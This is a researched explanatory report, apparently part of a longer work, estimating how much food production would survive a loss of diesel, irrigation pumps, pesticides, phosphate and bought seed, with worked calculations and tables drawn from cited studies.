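If refineries stopped everywhere, farmers would have only the fuel already in tanks. Moersdorf and colleagues compare an estimate of these stocks, 147 million tonnes of diesel and 172 million of gasoline, with the IEA's figure for the oil products that world agriculture used in 2018. Both are in tonnes of oil equivalent, a unit of energy. Diesel engines can't run on gasoline, so only the diesel counts:

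147 million ÷ 111 million tonnes a year = 1.3 years, or about 16 months

Moersdorf and colleagues treat this as about one year of normal machine work, and leave the gasoline for essential transport.

The stock might last longer if it were used only for crops. If farmers worked all of the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland the way the Michigan farm does, at 52 litres per hectare, they would use about 78 billion litres of diesel a year, or about 68 million tonnes of oil equivalent. The other 43 million tonnes presumably go to irrigation pumps, livestock, forestry and heating. At 68 million tonnes a year, the diesel would last 26 months, and longer if farmers skipped tillage.

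Most heavy trucks also burn diesel, which moves the estimate in the opposite direction. Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024) calculated in *Wood Gasification* that the stocks could power both the production and the transport of food for a mean of 195 days at current rates, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 158 and 481 days. The mean is oddly close to the bottom of that range, whose geometric midpoint is 276 days. At either 195 or 276 days, the fuel would run out in well under a year. If refining stopped on 1 October, 195 days of fuel would last until mid-April, when American farmers are getting ready to plant maize.

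Denkenberger worked on both studies, so the 16 months and the 195 days are not independent estimates. They differ because they are estimates of different things. A government that reserved diesel for tractors could fuel at least one more planting and harvest, but it would need another way to feed its cities.

Diesel stocks also have to be in the country that needs them. *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, by Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues, examines New Zealand, which imports all its diesel. A rule announced in 2022 would require fuel companies to hold 21 days' worth, or 213 million litres. Farms use 295 million litres a year off the road, which alone would use up the reserve in under nine months. But farms account for only 8% of the country's diesel use, and other users would draw on the reserve too. Even if the whole country cut its use by 90%, the reserve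 would last only about seven months. New Zealand's emergency fuel plan lists critical users such as hospitals and food distributors, but apparently not farm machinery.

Oil exporters can also run short of fuel. Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries led to nationwide fuel shortages in 2026. President Putin ordered a strict delivery schedule for farms in June, but in July the agriculture minister still spoke of "rough patches on the ground", according to The Moscow Times' *Agriculture Minister Admits to ‘Rough Patches’ as Fuel Shortages Squeeze Some Farmers* (2026). Russia had these shortages even though its railways, power stations and ministries were working. If the electricity failed, people would also have to get diesel out of the depots without the usual pumps.

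Diesel stored in good conditions keeps for 6–24 months, which limits how long rationing can make the stock last. The figure of 147 million tonnes may also be too high for a year like 2026, when the world was already short of diesel.

### Growing the fuel

Farmers can grow crops to make a replacement for diesel. Boyd and colleagues calculated how much land and diesel New Zealand would need to feed its 5.1 million people on a single food, and how much canola, an oilseed, it would have to grow to replace that diesel. The table's figures are for normal weather and a 20 km round trip to the mill or dairy. The canola area includes the land needed to fuel the canola harvest itself.

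| Food | Land for food, hectares | Diesel, million litres a year | Canola for fuel, hectares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat | 117,000 | 5.4 | 4,600 |
| Potatoes | 84,000 | 12.3 | 10,600 |
| Milk powder | 642,000 | 38.7 | 33,200 |

In this example, producing a bare minimum of food takes less than 2% of the diesel that New Zealand's farms use now, although nobody would live on wheat alone. The wheat would cover 24% of the country's grain land, and the canola about 1%. A severe nuclear winter would shrink both crops, and the canola could then take up about 7% of the grain land.

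The wheat figure is probably somewhat low. It uses an Australian average of 43 litres per hectare, and Australian growers expected only about 2.4 tonnes of wheat per hectare in 2026. Boyd and colleagues assume 9.9 tonnes for New Zealand, so combines and trucks there have much more grain to handle per hectare. Even if it took twice as much fuel, the wheat would need less than 4% of the diesel that farms use now.

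A hectare of canola yields about 3.1 tonnes of seed, and 40% of that weight comes out as oil. Biodiesel made from this oil replaces about 1,230 litres of diesel, after allowing for its lower energy content. That is enough to grow and deliver the wheat from 27 hectares.

Canola needs nitrogen too. If a lack of fertilizer halved its yield, a hectare would give about 550 litres of fuel after subtracting the 62 litres used to grow it. To supply all the world's cropland at the Michigan rate, farmers would have to plant about a tenth of it with canola. That would take a lot of land away from food, but most horse-powered farms used a larger share of their land to feed their horses.

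Factories are a bigger obstacle than land. Making biodiesel takes methanol, and making renewable diesel, which suits ordinary engines better, takes hydrogen. New Zealand produces both, and one plant there already presses about enough canola oil, though currently for food. But Boyd and colleagues assume that the electricity stays on and a fuel refinery already exists, and they leave out shortages of fertilizer, pesticides and spare parts. Their result therefore applies to a country that has lost its imports, and much less to a world without power. In that world, farmers would also have to grow the first canola crop using stored diesel.

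### Wood gas

An engine can run on wood if a gasifier first turns the wood into a mixture of gases that the engine can burn. A gasifier is essentially a stove with too little air, and the mixture it makes includes carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Perhaps more than a million vehicles ran on such fuels during the Second World War. The US emergency management agency, FEMA, later sponsored instructions for building a simple gasifier. The gasifier's designers mounted one on the front of a tractor and ran the tractor in the field on wood chips alone.

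Diesel engines running on wood gas still need a little diesel to ignite the gas. Dry wood contains about 15 megajoules per kilogram, and a gasifier might pass on 70% of that, so 3.4 kg of wood replaces a litre of diesel. Replacing 85% of the fuel for a hectare of maize would take about 150 kg of wood, so the amount of wood needed is not the problem.

The gasifier is awkward to use, however. FAO's *The need for continued practical tests* describes a converted Massey Ferguson tractor with a fuel bunker of 0.2 cubic metres. If that holds about 50 kg of wood, a full load is equivalent to 15 litres of diesel, enough to chisel-plough a couple of hectares. Someone also has to chop and dry the wood. Williams and Denkenberger (2025) studied whether modified cars running on wood gas could generate the electricity needed to make their own wood chips.

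Nelson and colleagues estimate that wood gas, fuller use of vehicles and lower food consumption could together make the fuel stocks last 757 days instead of 195. In their analysis, cutting food consumption to the minimum extended the diesel most. How soon people began fitting gasifiers and how fast they fitted them also mattered. Diesel remained the limiting fuel in every case.

### Animals and hands

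Moersdorf and colleagues assume one draft animal can typically work 7.4 hectares, but use 5 hectares in their calculations because modern cattle are not bred for draft work. At that rate, the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need 300 million animals. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, which is enough, but few of them have ever worn a yoke. Many large grain farms have no animals at all, and hardly anyone in rich countries makes ox ploughs. A country short of food would also be slaughtering cattle to save feed, so it would first have to pick out the animals worth training.

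Horses are faster than oxen, but there are far fewer of them and they breed slowly. A herd grows by about 25% a year if half of it are mares, two-thirds of the mares raise a foal each year and 8% of the herd dies annually. At that rate, it doubles in three years and grows ninefold in about ten. A foal is also of little use in harness until it is about three, so breeding would come too late for the first few harvests.

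Human labour could start replacing diesel machinery at once, but it would take many people. A combine with a 9-metre header moving at 6 km an hour covers about 5 hectares an hour, or 50 in a long day. A person with a scythe cuts perhaps 0.4 hectares a day, so matching the machine takes 125 people just to cut the crop, and more to bind, cart and thresh it. Over a 20-day harvest, New Zealand's minimum 117,000 hectares of wheat would need about 15,000 people to cut it and several times as many helpers. A country of 5 million could find that many people, but it would also need enough scythes.

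Nebraska would have a harder time with its 10.3 million acres of maize. At 180 bushels an acre, the harvest would take 23 million working days if each person picked 80 bushels a day by hand. That is nearly 390,000 people picking for two months, in a state of about 2 million. Most of them would have to move out to the fields and would need food and housing there. They might pick much of the crop, but they would still have to prepare the land for the next one without the tractors that let so few people farm so much land.

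## How much food depends on electric and diesel irrigation pumps?

In the Nebraska budget, the pump that waters a hectare of maize burns about five times as much diesel as all the farmer's machines. Most farmland has no such pump because it relies on rain alone. The World Bank's *Water for Food* gives the usual estimate that irrigation covers about 20% of farmland and produces about 40% of the food.

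A worldwide loss of pumps would reduce food production by much less than 40%, because many irrigated fields would still get some rain and much irrigation water flows to the crop by gravity. But in the driest farming regions the loss would be very large and could happen within weeks.

### What irrigation adds to the rain

*Contribution of irrigation to the production of maize, wheat, and rice* (Ai, Boulange and colleagues, 2024) traces the 40% figure back to a 1992 book by Sandra Postel, which gave the first estimate, 36%. FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) gives 48% for 2022, but that is a share of the crops' value, and irrigated farmers grow more fruit and vegetables, which sell for more than grain. FAO estimates that irrigated land has 76% higher yields, 25% more harvests a year and crops worth 45% more. Together, these differences mean an irrigated hectare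 produces 3.2 times as much crop value a year as a rainfed one (1.76 × 1.25 × 1.45).

All of these shares measure what farmers grow on irrigated land. Siebert and Döll (2010), in *Quantifying blue and green virtual water contents in global crop production*, estimated how much of it would remain without irrigation. Their model tracks soil water day by day for 26 classes of crop, in squares about 9 km across. They let the irrigated crops use only rain and lowered the yields to match the water shortage. In 1998–2002, 43% of the world's cereals came from irrigated land, and without irrigation that land would have produced 47% less:

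0.43 × 0.47 = 20% of all cereals

Irrigated land keeps about half its harvest in this calculation because rain was already supplying 44% of the water its crops used. Rice shows the same difference. About 77% of it comes from irrigated land, but production would fall by only 39%. (Ai and colleagues call the 77% irrigation's "contribution", which is easy to mistake for the loss.)

FAO's newer figures give a similar result. If irrigated yields are 76% higher, losing irrigation cuts them by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.76, or 43%, and 43% of a 40% share of production is 17%. This is a rough check because irrigated farmers also tend to buy more fertilizer, which makes the effect of water look larger, and to farm drier land, which makes it look smaller. *Global irrigation contribution to wheat and maize yield* compares the yields farmers could attain with and without irrigation, and finds a smaller gap of 34% for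 wheat and 22% for maize, with wide margins of error. A fifth of the world's cereals is therefore a reasonable estimate, though perhaps slightly high.

The losses vary widely by region. Siebert and Döll estimate them at 66% of cereals in northern Africa and 45% in southern Asia, but 1.2% in western Europe. Ai and colleagues find that among the 20 largest wheat producers, irrigation accounts for more than 40% of the crop in Egypt, Pakistan, India, China and Iran, and less than 20% in the other fifteen.

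### Canals and wells

Gravity can carry water from behind a dam or weir through canals to the fields, even in a blackout if people can work the gates by hand. Nearly all well water needs a pump. *Groundwater use for irrigation* (Siebert, Burke and colleagues, 2010) found that 38% of the world's 301 million irrigated hectares were equipped to use groundwater, which supplied 43% of the irrigation water that crops consumed. About two-thirds of the land equipped to use groundwater was in India, China and the United States.

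Some river and canal water needs pumping too. According to FAO's *Irrigation management*, canals in the Nile Delta often run below the level of the fields, so farmers have to lift the water the last metre or two. Sprinklers need pressure wherever the water comes from. In the United States, powered pumps watered 13.0 million acres from surface sources in 2023, according to USDA's *Energy Expenses for Pumps by Type of Energy Used*. That is about two-thirds of the 19.6 million acres that used surface or off-farm water.

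These figures allow a rough estimate of how much grain depends on pumps. The last three rows below are based on the assumptions that land irrigated with groundwater has the same crops and yields as other irrigated land, and that grain losses are proportional to the missing water.

| | Share of world cereals |
| --- | --- |
| Grown on irrigated land | 43% |
| Lost if all irrigation stopped | 20% |
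| Grown on land equipped for groundwater | 16% |
| Lost if groundwater pumping stopped | 9% |
| Lost if every powered pump stopped | 9–16% |

The top of the last range assumes that the American figure of two-thirds holds for all surface water. That is surely too high for Asia's canals, where much of the water flows by gravity. But groundwater use has been growing, and farmers often use wells to grow a dry-season crop that would fail completely on rain alone. The best guess seems to be that about a tenth of the world's cereal production, or slightly more, depends on electric and diesel pumps.

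### The energy to lift water

A cubic metre of water weighs 1,000 kg, so raising it one metre takes 1,000 × 9.81 = 9,810 joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, enough to raise 367 cubic metres by one metre if nothing is lost. Qin, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Global energy use and carbon emissions from irrigated agriculture*, therefore calculate pumping energy as

energy in kWh = V × H ÷ (367 × η)

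V is the volume of water in cubic metres and η is the share of the energy that ends up in the water. H is the total height in metres that the pump has to overcome. It is the sum of the depth of the water table, the drawdown (how far the water level in the well falls while the pump runs) and the pressure required, with one bar equivalent to about 10 metres. Qin and colleagues allow 0.69 bar for friction in the pipes and 0.41 bar for flooding a field from a well, but 3 bar for sprinklers.

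Take a hectare of wheat that needs 300 mm of irrigation, or 3,000 cubic metres, from a water table 20 metres down. With 4 metres of drawdown and 11 metres for pressure and friction, H is 35 metres. If an electric pump passes on 35% of its energy,

3,000 × 35 ÷ (367 × 0.35) = 820 kWh

A diesel pump that passes on 25% would use about 115 litres. That is more than twice the 52 litres the Michigan farm uses for all its machine work and hauling on a hectare of maize. Flooded rice can need far more water, partly because so much seeps into the ground. The table assumes 1,000 mm for rice and keeps everything else the same:

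| Depth to water | Wheat, electric | Wheat, diesel | Rice, electric | Rice, diesel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 470 kWh | 65 litres | 1,600 kWh | 220 litres |
| 20 m | 820 kWh | 115 litres | 2,700 kWh | 380 litres |
| 50 m | 1,500 kWh | 210 litres | 5,100 kWh | 710 litres |
| 100 m | 2,700 kWh | 375 litres | 9,000 kWh | 1,250 litres |

Depth also determines whether people could pump the water themselves. Someone pedalling or treading a pump all day does perhaps half a kilowatt-hour of work. Raising the wheat's 3,000 cubic metres by 5 metres takes 41 kWh even with a perfectly efficient pump, or about 80 days' work. Raising it by 24 metres takes nearly 400 days' work. One person could therefore just about water a hectare of wheat from a very shallow well, but a deep well would need several people working all season.

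Irrigation worldwide used 1,896 petajoules of energy a year in 2000–2010, according to Qin and colleagues, and groundwater pumping accounted for 89% of that. They attribute 1,234 petajoules of the total, or about 29 million tonnes of oil equivalent, to diesel pumps on wells. If that is right, these pumps account for about two-thirds of the fuel that world agriculture uses beyond field work. The world's stored diesel would then last about 18 months if it were reserved for field work and these pumps, compared with 26 months for field work alone.

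The diesel figure is probably too high for today. Qin and colleagues had no worldwide count of pumps by fuel, so they inferred the split from how far the electricity grid reached into irrigated areas. Their estimate of total energy use may also be too high. They estimate that US irrigation uses 205 petajoules a year, while *Greenhouse gas emissions from US irrigation pumping* estimates 156 petajoules for pumps on farms in 2018.

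### India, Pakistan and Iran

India pumps more groundwater for farming than any other country. A government assessment for 2025, reported in *India Groundwater Extraction 60.63%* (2026), puts the country's extraction at 247 billion cubic metres, 87% of it for irrigation. Most of India's rain falls in the summer monsoon, so wheat, which grows through the dry winter, relies heavily on stored or pumped water.

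The Ministry of Jal Shakti's *6th Census of Minor Irrigation Schemes* counted the wells in 2017–18. It leaves out the large canal projects. There were 21.9 million groundwater schemes, each serving about three hectares on average:

| Type of well | Number, millions | Change since 2013–14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dug well | 8.3 | −6% |
| Shallow tubewell | 5.6 | −6% |
| Medium tubewell | 4.3 | +36% |
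| Deep tubewell | 3.8 | +43% |

In India, electricity ran 76% of all the schemes in use, diesel 22%, and human or animal power 0.9%. At the average rates in Qin and colleagues, a diesel pump uses more than twice as much energy per cubic metre as an electric one. If each pump lifted the same amount of water, diesel would supply about 41% of the energy. That is well below their worldwide figure of 74%, even though India is the largest user.

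If the grid failed, farmers couldn't connect a diesel engine directly to most of these pumps. About 58% were submersibles, whose electric motors sit at the bottom of the well, so farmers would need generators to run them. The 37% that were centrifugal pumps are easier to drive with an engine. But a pump at the surface can suck water up only 7 or 8 metres, and the shift to deeper wells suggests that India's water is getting harder to reach.

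The price of electricity has encouraged that shift. Tamil Nadu and Punjab give farmers free power (Basu 2026, *Explained*), so pumping more costs them nothing extra. Gujarat instead began moving farms onto separate power lines in 2003 and rations their electricity to about eight hours a day. Separate lines could be useful in a long shortage because the power company can keep the pumps running while it cuts off other customers, though it could just as easily cut off the pumps and keep supplying the others.

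India's neighbours depend more on diesel. SANDRP (2026), a network that follows dams and rivers in the region, reports that diesel powers 74–90% of the tubewells in Nepal, Pakistan and Bangladesh, although cheap solar panels may have lowered those shares. In Pakistan, many farmers use well water to supplement canals from the Indus, so they would still have some water without fuel. Groundwater irrigation in Pakistan used 43 gigajoules per hectare in one study, equivalent to about 1,200 litres of diesel and more than six times the American average.

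Iran has fewer wells than India, but each supplies about twelve times as much water on average. *Comparative LCA of diesel and grid electricity for agricultural irrigation in Iran* counts about 416,000 wells, with 220,000 on the grid and 180,000 on diesel. Together they supply more than 50 billion cubic metres a year. A blackout or a fuel shortage alone would leave many wells running, but a disaster that cut off both grid electricity and diesel would stop nearly all of them.

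### The North China Plain and the American High Plains

Most of the rain on the North China Plain falls in summer, so in the usual wheat–maize rotation the maize gets most of it. The wheat needs irrigation in the dry spring, and much of that water comes from wells. Losing the pumps in April would therefore hurt the wheat badly, while losing them in a wet July might do little harm to the maize. Nationally, irrigation accounts for more than half of China's maize, wheat and rice, according to Ai and colleagues. China has about 19 million hectares equipped for groundwater irrigation, half as many as India, and uses a little over half as much energy as India does for irrigation.

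American irrigation depends on far fewer pumps. USDA's *Irrigation and Water Management* reports that farmers irrigated 53.1 million acres (21.5 million hectares) in 2023, and that 456,058 wells supplied 54% of the water. Fewer than 1% of these wells flowed without a pump. The average depth to water at the start of the season was 96 feet (29 metres).

On the High Plains, which run from South Dakota to Texas, farmers rely almost entirely on wells. These figures cover whole states, parts of which lie outside the High Plains:

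| State | Powered pumps | Hectares watered from wells | Hectares watered from surface sources | Pumping cost per hectare, wells only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nebraska | 70,757 | 2.8 million | 0.15 million | $125 |
| Kansas | 19,582 | 0.9 million | 0.04 million | $134 |
| Texas | 70,223 | 1.3 million | 0.11 million | $215 |

Texas farmers probably pay more mainly because their water is deeper and they need more of it. Each pump in Nebraska serves about 42 hectares, so a government short of diesel or generators could keep a lot of maize alive by supplying a few tens of thousands of sites, whereas in India it would have to reach millions of farmers.

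Going by McClure's planning yields, many Nebraska growers would still get a little over half their usual crop without their pumps. Yields would fall further in the drier southwest of the region, where some farmers would have to go back to sorghum or grazing. Most American maize is fed to animals or made into ethanol, whereas people eat most of the wheat and rice grown in northern India and Pakistan.

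### A loss within weeks

A halt in fertilizer supply does not affect a farmer who has already spread the season's nitrogen until the next crop, but if the irrigation pump stops, the crop in the field has only the water left in the soil.

How long that lasts depends mainly on the soil and the weather. Suppose wheat has roots a metre deep in a loam that holds 150 mm of usable water, and takes up 6 mm a day around flowering. Growth suffers once about half the water is gone, so a full soil lasts 75 ÷ 6, or about 12 days. A sandy soil that holds 60 mm lasts 5 days. If the farmer was about to irrigate when the power failed, the crop is short of water almost at once. Suppose a rice paddy has 50 mm of standing water and loses 10 mm a day to the air and the ground. The standing water is gone after 5 days, although the mud supplies the rice for some time longer.

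The same shortage does most damage at flowering. In maize, drought delays the silks that catch the pollen. If they appear after most of the pollen has fallen, the ear sets few grains, and later rain can't add any. FAO has long used a simple formula for such losses:

share of yield lost = k × share of the crop's water that is missing

For maize, k is about 0.4 during leafy growth, 1.5 at flowering and 0.2 during ripening. A crop that gets half the water it needs at flowering would therefore lose about 75% of its yield, but only 20% if the shortage came during leafy growth. The formula is crude, and it becomes unreliable when the shortage is severe.

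This means the first loss after a sudden halt could be larger than Siebert and Döll's estimates for the affected fields. Their model averages the effect over a whole season's water balance, but a real halt could come when a dense, heavily fertilized crop needs the most water. It could also come just before harvest or during the monsoon, when many farmers have their pumps off anyway. Crops around the world are at different stages on any given day, so a halt could not hit all of them at the worst moment.

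Short power cuts do much less harm, because the soil stores water. Farmers in Gujarat manage with electricity for a third of the day by watering during those hours. The Indian census also suggests that ordinary power shortages are a minor problem for most wells. About 14% of the schemes in use were working below capacity, and only 8.3% of the wells with such constraints, or roughly 1% of all wells, lacked adequate power. Breakdowns (41%) and too little water in the well (33%) were far more common causes.

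These figures describe how fully farmers used their wells and cannot be converted into tonnes of lost grain. Harvest losses from power cuts or diesel shortages are hard to isolate, partly because demand for pumping peaks in dry years, when yields would fall anyway. During Sri Lanka's second rice crop of 2022, farmers were short of both fuel and fertilizer, and in North Korea in the 1990s, pumping stations lost power while fertilizer and diesel were also running out.

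After the first season, farmers could adapt to the loss of pumps better than to the loss of nitrogen. They could sow when the rains come, switch to millet or sorghum, or concentrate canal water on fewer fields. Their water supply would not keep shrinking each year, as soil nitrogen would without fertilizer, and where they had been overpumping, the water table would slowly rise. But they would mostly have to give up the dry-season crop, which in northern India means much of the wheat.

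### How much would solar pumps help?

A solar pump with its own panels needs neither diesel nor the grid. In the wheat example, each watering of 60 mm from a 20-metre water table takes about 165 kWh. Panels rated at 5 kilowatts might supply 20–25 kWh on a sunny day, enough to water the hectare once in about a week. Rice would need 27 kWh every day for 100 days, more than these panels could reliably provide, especially under monsoon clouds.

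In 2017–18 solar pumps made up 0.1% of India's minor irrigation schemes, or about 23,000. The share is certainly higher now, since the government has been subsidizing solar pumps through its PM-KUSUM programme. IISD's *PM‑KUSUM Can Cut Electricity Subsidies While Accelerating Solar Irrigation in India* supports the programme on financial grounds, because every farmer who moves to solar needs less subsidized electricity. But India has around 23 million irrigation pumps, according to Khambete's *Can grid-connected solar irrigation pumps help reduce groundwater use in Gujarat?*, so even a million solar pumps would be only about 4% of them.

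Some solar pumps would not work in a blackout. Some farmers connect their panels to the grid so that they can sell spare power, but ordinary grid-connected equipment switches itself off when the grid fails, to protect people repairing the lines. The panels could still run the pump if the farmer had a controller that can disconnect from the grid, or an electrician who could rewire the system.

With stand-alone solar pumps, pumping is free once the panels are paid for, and FAO warns that without limits on use this can speed up the depletion of groundwater. The same panels lift less water as the water table falls. If it sank from 20 to 50 metres in the wheat example, the pumping head, H, would rise from 35 to 65 metres and the panels would lift only a little over half as much. The pumps also wear out long before the panels do, so in a long emergency their owners would still need replacement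 motors and controllers, and someone to do repairs.

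## How much of the harvest depends on pesticides, phosphate and bought seed?

A field with enough nitrogen, fuel and water can still lose much of its crop to weeds, insects and disease. Farmers protect it with pesticides, which include insecticides, fungicides and herbicides (weedkillers). They also buy phosphate and potash fertilizers, which supply phosphorus and potassium, and many buy new seed every year.

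Losing pesticides could reduce the next harvest considerably. On land with a long history of fertilizer, losing phosphate and potash would do little harm for years. Without bought seed, maize yields would fall by perhaps a quarter, while wheat yields would hardly fall at all.

### Crop losses with and without protection

Weeds take light, water and nutrients from a crop. They do the most harm in the first weeks, when the crop is too small to shade them, so farmers apply herbicides early. Insects eat leaves, bore into stems and carry viruses from plant to plant. Fungi destroy leaves and rot grain. Most fungicides work best when applied before the fungus enters the leaf, so spraying two weeks late may save little of the crop.

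The standard estimates of what all this costs come from the University of Bonn. Oerke and Dehne (2004), in *Safeguarding production*, searched the literature on eight crops and estimated losses in 17 regions for 1996–98. They give two figures for each crop, both as a share of the yield it would reach with no pests at all. One is the loss with present protection, and the other is the loss if farmers did nothing. The last column below works out how far today's harvest would fall:

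| Crop | Loss with no protection | Loss with present protection | Fall in today's harvest if all protection stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barley | 48% | 27% | 29% |
| Wheat | 50% | 29% | 30% |
| Soybeans | 59% | 28% | 43% |
| Maize | 66% | 33% | 49% |
| Potatoes | 71% | 39% | 52% |
| Rice | 77% | 40% | 62% |

(For barley, maize and rice, the first figure is the sum of separate estimates for weeds, animals, diseases and viruses.) *Crop losses to pests* (Oerke, 2005), an update for 2001–03, gives similar estimates, with potential losses ranging from about 50% in wheat to over 80% in cotton.

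The figures for current losses look fairly solid, because a quite different method gives similar results. In an online survey in 2016–17, 219 crop-health experts in 67 countries estimated the damage from 137 pests and diseases, excluding ordinary weeds. Their estimates work out to losses of 21.5% for wheat, 30% for rice, 22.5% for maize, 17% for potatoes and 21% for soybeans. These are within three percentage points of Oerke's 2001–03 estimates, except for potatoes, which Oerke put at 32%. But the survey is crude. Experts chose from five bands, one of which ran from 20% to 60%, and the analysts then scaled the answers down for how widely each pest spreads and whether farmers already control it.

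The figures for crops grown without protection are much less reliable, because they rest largely on trials that compare sprayed and unsprayed plots. Critics point out that these plots are often tiny, many are on research stations rather than farms, and researchers sometimes make pest attacks worse than they would naturally be to get a clear result.

A bigger problem for estimating the effect of losing pesticides is that "no protection" also rules out hoeing and weeding by machine. Oerke and Dehne keep fertilizer, irrigation and crop varieties unchanged but remove every kind of pest control. Farmers without herbicide would hoe, and after a season or two they would change their rotations and look for resistant varieties. Some insecticide use also increases the pests it is meant to control. In Southeast Asia, heavy spraying killed the natural enemies of the brown planthopper, a rice pest, and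 large outbreaks followed.

Oerke also found that crop losses had not fallen significantly in 40 years, even though pesticide use had clearly increased. The pesticides let farmers grow denser, more heavily fertilized crops, which are more vulnerable to pests, without losing a larger share of the harvest. Today's farms are therefore more exposed to a sudden loss of pesticides than the farms of 1960 were.

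One can get a more realistic range by separating weeds from everything else. Across the eight crops, Oerke and Dehne put the potential loss at 32% from weeds, 18% from animals and 15% from fungi and bacteria. Farmers prevent 68%, 39% and 32% of these losses respectively, so in percentage points of pest-free yield, protection saves

weeds 22 + animals 7 + diseases 5 = 34

Present losses from the three groups are then 65 − 34 = 31 points, which leaves a harvest of 69. If farmers lost all protection, the harvest would fall by 34 ÷ 69, or 49%. If they could still control weeds as well as they do now, it would fall by 12 ÷ 69, or 17%. The outcome therefore depends mostly on weeding. Sri Lanka's harvest after its 2021 ban doesn't narrow this range, because farmers lost pesticides and fertilizer at the same time.

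The effect of losing crop protection would vary widely by region. Protection saves about 30% of the potential barley crop in northwest Europe, where farmers spray against fungi as well as weeds. In regions with less intensive farming it saves 10–20%, nearly all of it by weeding. Losing protection would reduce harvests less where farmers already lose a lot to pests, as many do in sub-Saharan Africa.

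### The labour of weeding

*Weed impacts on crop yields*, from the Weed Science Society of America, lists average North American yield losses with no weed control: 72% for sugar beet, 52% for soybeans, 50% for maize, 44% for potatoes and 23% for winter wheat. Wheat loses less partly because farmers sow it in narrow rows, so it soon shades the ground.

Hand weeding can prevent most of this loss, but it takes a lot of work. A review of weeding machines, *Crop detection technologies, mechanical weeding executive parts and working performance*, cites about 50 person-days per hectare in Zambia. On Dutch organic farms, hand weeding takes about 45 hours per hectare for transplanted vegetables and over 175 hours for onions grown from seed.

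*Beyond yield* reports that rice farmers in Bangladesh estimated weeding without herbicides would cost an average of $98.50 an acre. At the local wage of $3.20–7 a day, that is 35–76 days of work per hectare, similar to the figure for Zambia. The farmers already spend $43.70 an acre on hand weeding and $1–3 on herbicide, so the herbicide saves more than half the labour. They also have to weed within about three weeks, and wages rise because they all need workers at once.

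A family with one hectare and three adults could do 50 days of weeding in 17 days, just inside that window. At 50 days per hectare, weeding Nebraska's roughly 4.2 million hectares of maize by hand would take 210 million days of work, or 5 million people working for six weeks. That is more than twice the state's population and far more people than picking the crop by hand would need. For the whole United States, ScienceBlog's *National Center for Food & Agricultural Policy Releases Study on Herbicide Use* reports an estimate that replacing herbicides completely would take 70 million more farm workers. With 7 million workers instead of the existing 1 million, farmers would still lose 20% of their crops.

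Machines greatly reduce the labour of weeding. *Transforming labor requirement, crop yield, and profitability with precision dry-direct seeding* reports a trial in eastern India in which weeding rice twice by hand took nine times as much labour as mechanical weeding, and 2–4.5 times as much as methods that included herbicide. On a large farm, a tractor can pull a row of hoes between the maize rows using a few litres of diesel per hectare. This misses the weeds within the rows, and wet soil can keep the tractor out of the field when weeds are growing fastest, but it would probably save most of the crop. Farmers could therefore do without herbicides far more easily if they had fuel. However, American farmers would need enough row cultivators, and many who stopped tilling years ago no longer own one.

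Leaving land bare for a season also controls weeds, as it did on Broadbalk before herbicides, but the land grows no crop that season. Johnston and Poulton (2018) report in *The importance of long‐term experiments in agriculture* that from 1926 this practice took a fifth of the field out of production each year.

### Why phosphate and potash run out slowly

Nitrogen leaves the soil easily, but phosphate sticks to iron, aluminium and calcium, and clay holds potassium. A crop takes up only part of the phosphate applied each year, and most of the rest stays in the field. Plants can take up much of that remainder over the following decades, although scientists once thought the soil locked it away for good.

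From 1965 to 2007, farmers worldwide applied an average of 550 kg of phosphorus per hectare, while crops took up 225 kg, according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular speciation and transformation of soil legacy phosphorus*. They cite estimates that the surplus in the soil could meet the world's crop needs for about 9–22 years, but most of it is in fields in Europe, China and other places where farmers have applied far more than their crops needed.

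The oldest evidence is from Rothamsted, the English research station that runs Broadbalk. On a field called the Exhaustion Land, some plots got phosphate and potash from 1856 to 1901 and none afterwards. The effect on yields became clear once researchers began giving the whole field nitrogen. In 1970–75, some 70 years after the last application, these plots yielded 4.2 tonnes of barley per hectare, compared with 1.8 on plots that had received neither phosphate nor potash since 1856. The trial can't separate the effect of phosphate from that of potash, and it doesn't show that the plots fertilized until 1901 yielded as much as freshly fertilized ones would have.

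In a Bavarian trial, plots got no phosphate for 36 years but all other nutrients (von Tucher, Hörndl and Schmidhalter, 2017, *Interaction of soil pH and phosphorus efficacy*). On plots that also got lime to keep the soil from turning acid, wheat yields showed no significant decline over the period, while barley fell by about 7% and beet by 27%. Unlimed plots did worse, with beet yielding 46% of normal over the most recent crop cycles, compared with 74% on limed plots. Plants can use less of the phosphate in acid soil, so a farmer who lost access to lime as well as phosphate fertilizer would run short of phosphate sooner.

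Poor soils are the exception. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The response of soil Olsen-P to the P budgets*, compared three Chinese sites over 22 years. All the plots below got nitrogen and potassium, and the yields are averages for the whole period:

| Soil | Available phosphorus at the start, mg/kg | Crop | Yield with phosphate, t/ha | Yield without, t/ha | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
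| Black soil, northeast | 11.8 | Maize | 9.0 | 8.0 | 12% |
| Chalky soil, centre | 6.5 | Maize | 6.8 | 4.1 | 40% |
| Chalky soil, centre | 6.5 | Wheat | 6.5 | 2.9 | 55% |
| Acid soil, south | 4.7 | Maize | 2.9 | 1.2 | 59% |
| Acid soil, south | 4.7 | Wheat | 1.0 | 0.5 | 55% |

Without phosphate, crops tended to lose more yield on soils that had less phosphorus to begin with. On the acid soil, yields without phosphate were close to zero after 15 years. Even with phosphate, yields there fell after ten years because nitrogen fertilizer had made the soil more acid, and only the plots that also got manure kept yielding well. Each treatment had only one plot per site, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

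Liu and colleagues, who appear to have studied the same experiment on the black soil, calculated that maize yields took about 20 years without phosphate to fall by 10%. Wheat yields can fall by far more than that in their first year without nitrogen. A phosphate shortage of a year or two, like that of 2026, should therefore do little harm on land with good phosphate reserves, though it can hurt farmers on poor soils immediately.

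The trials provide less evidence about potash. Clay soils can usually release potassium for decades, but sandy soils hold little and may run short within a few years. Grain contains only a small part of a cereal plant's potassium, and most of the rest is in the straw. Farmers who leave the straw in the field therefore use up the soil's reserves much more slowly than those who sell it or burn it as fuel.

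### Why saved maize seed yields less

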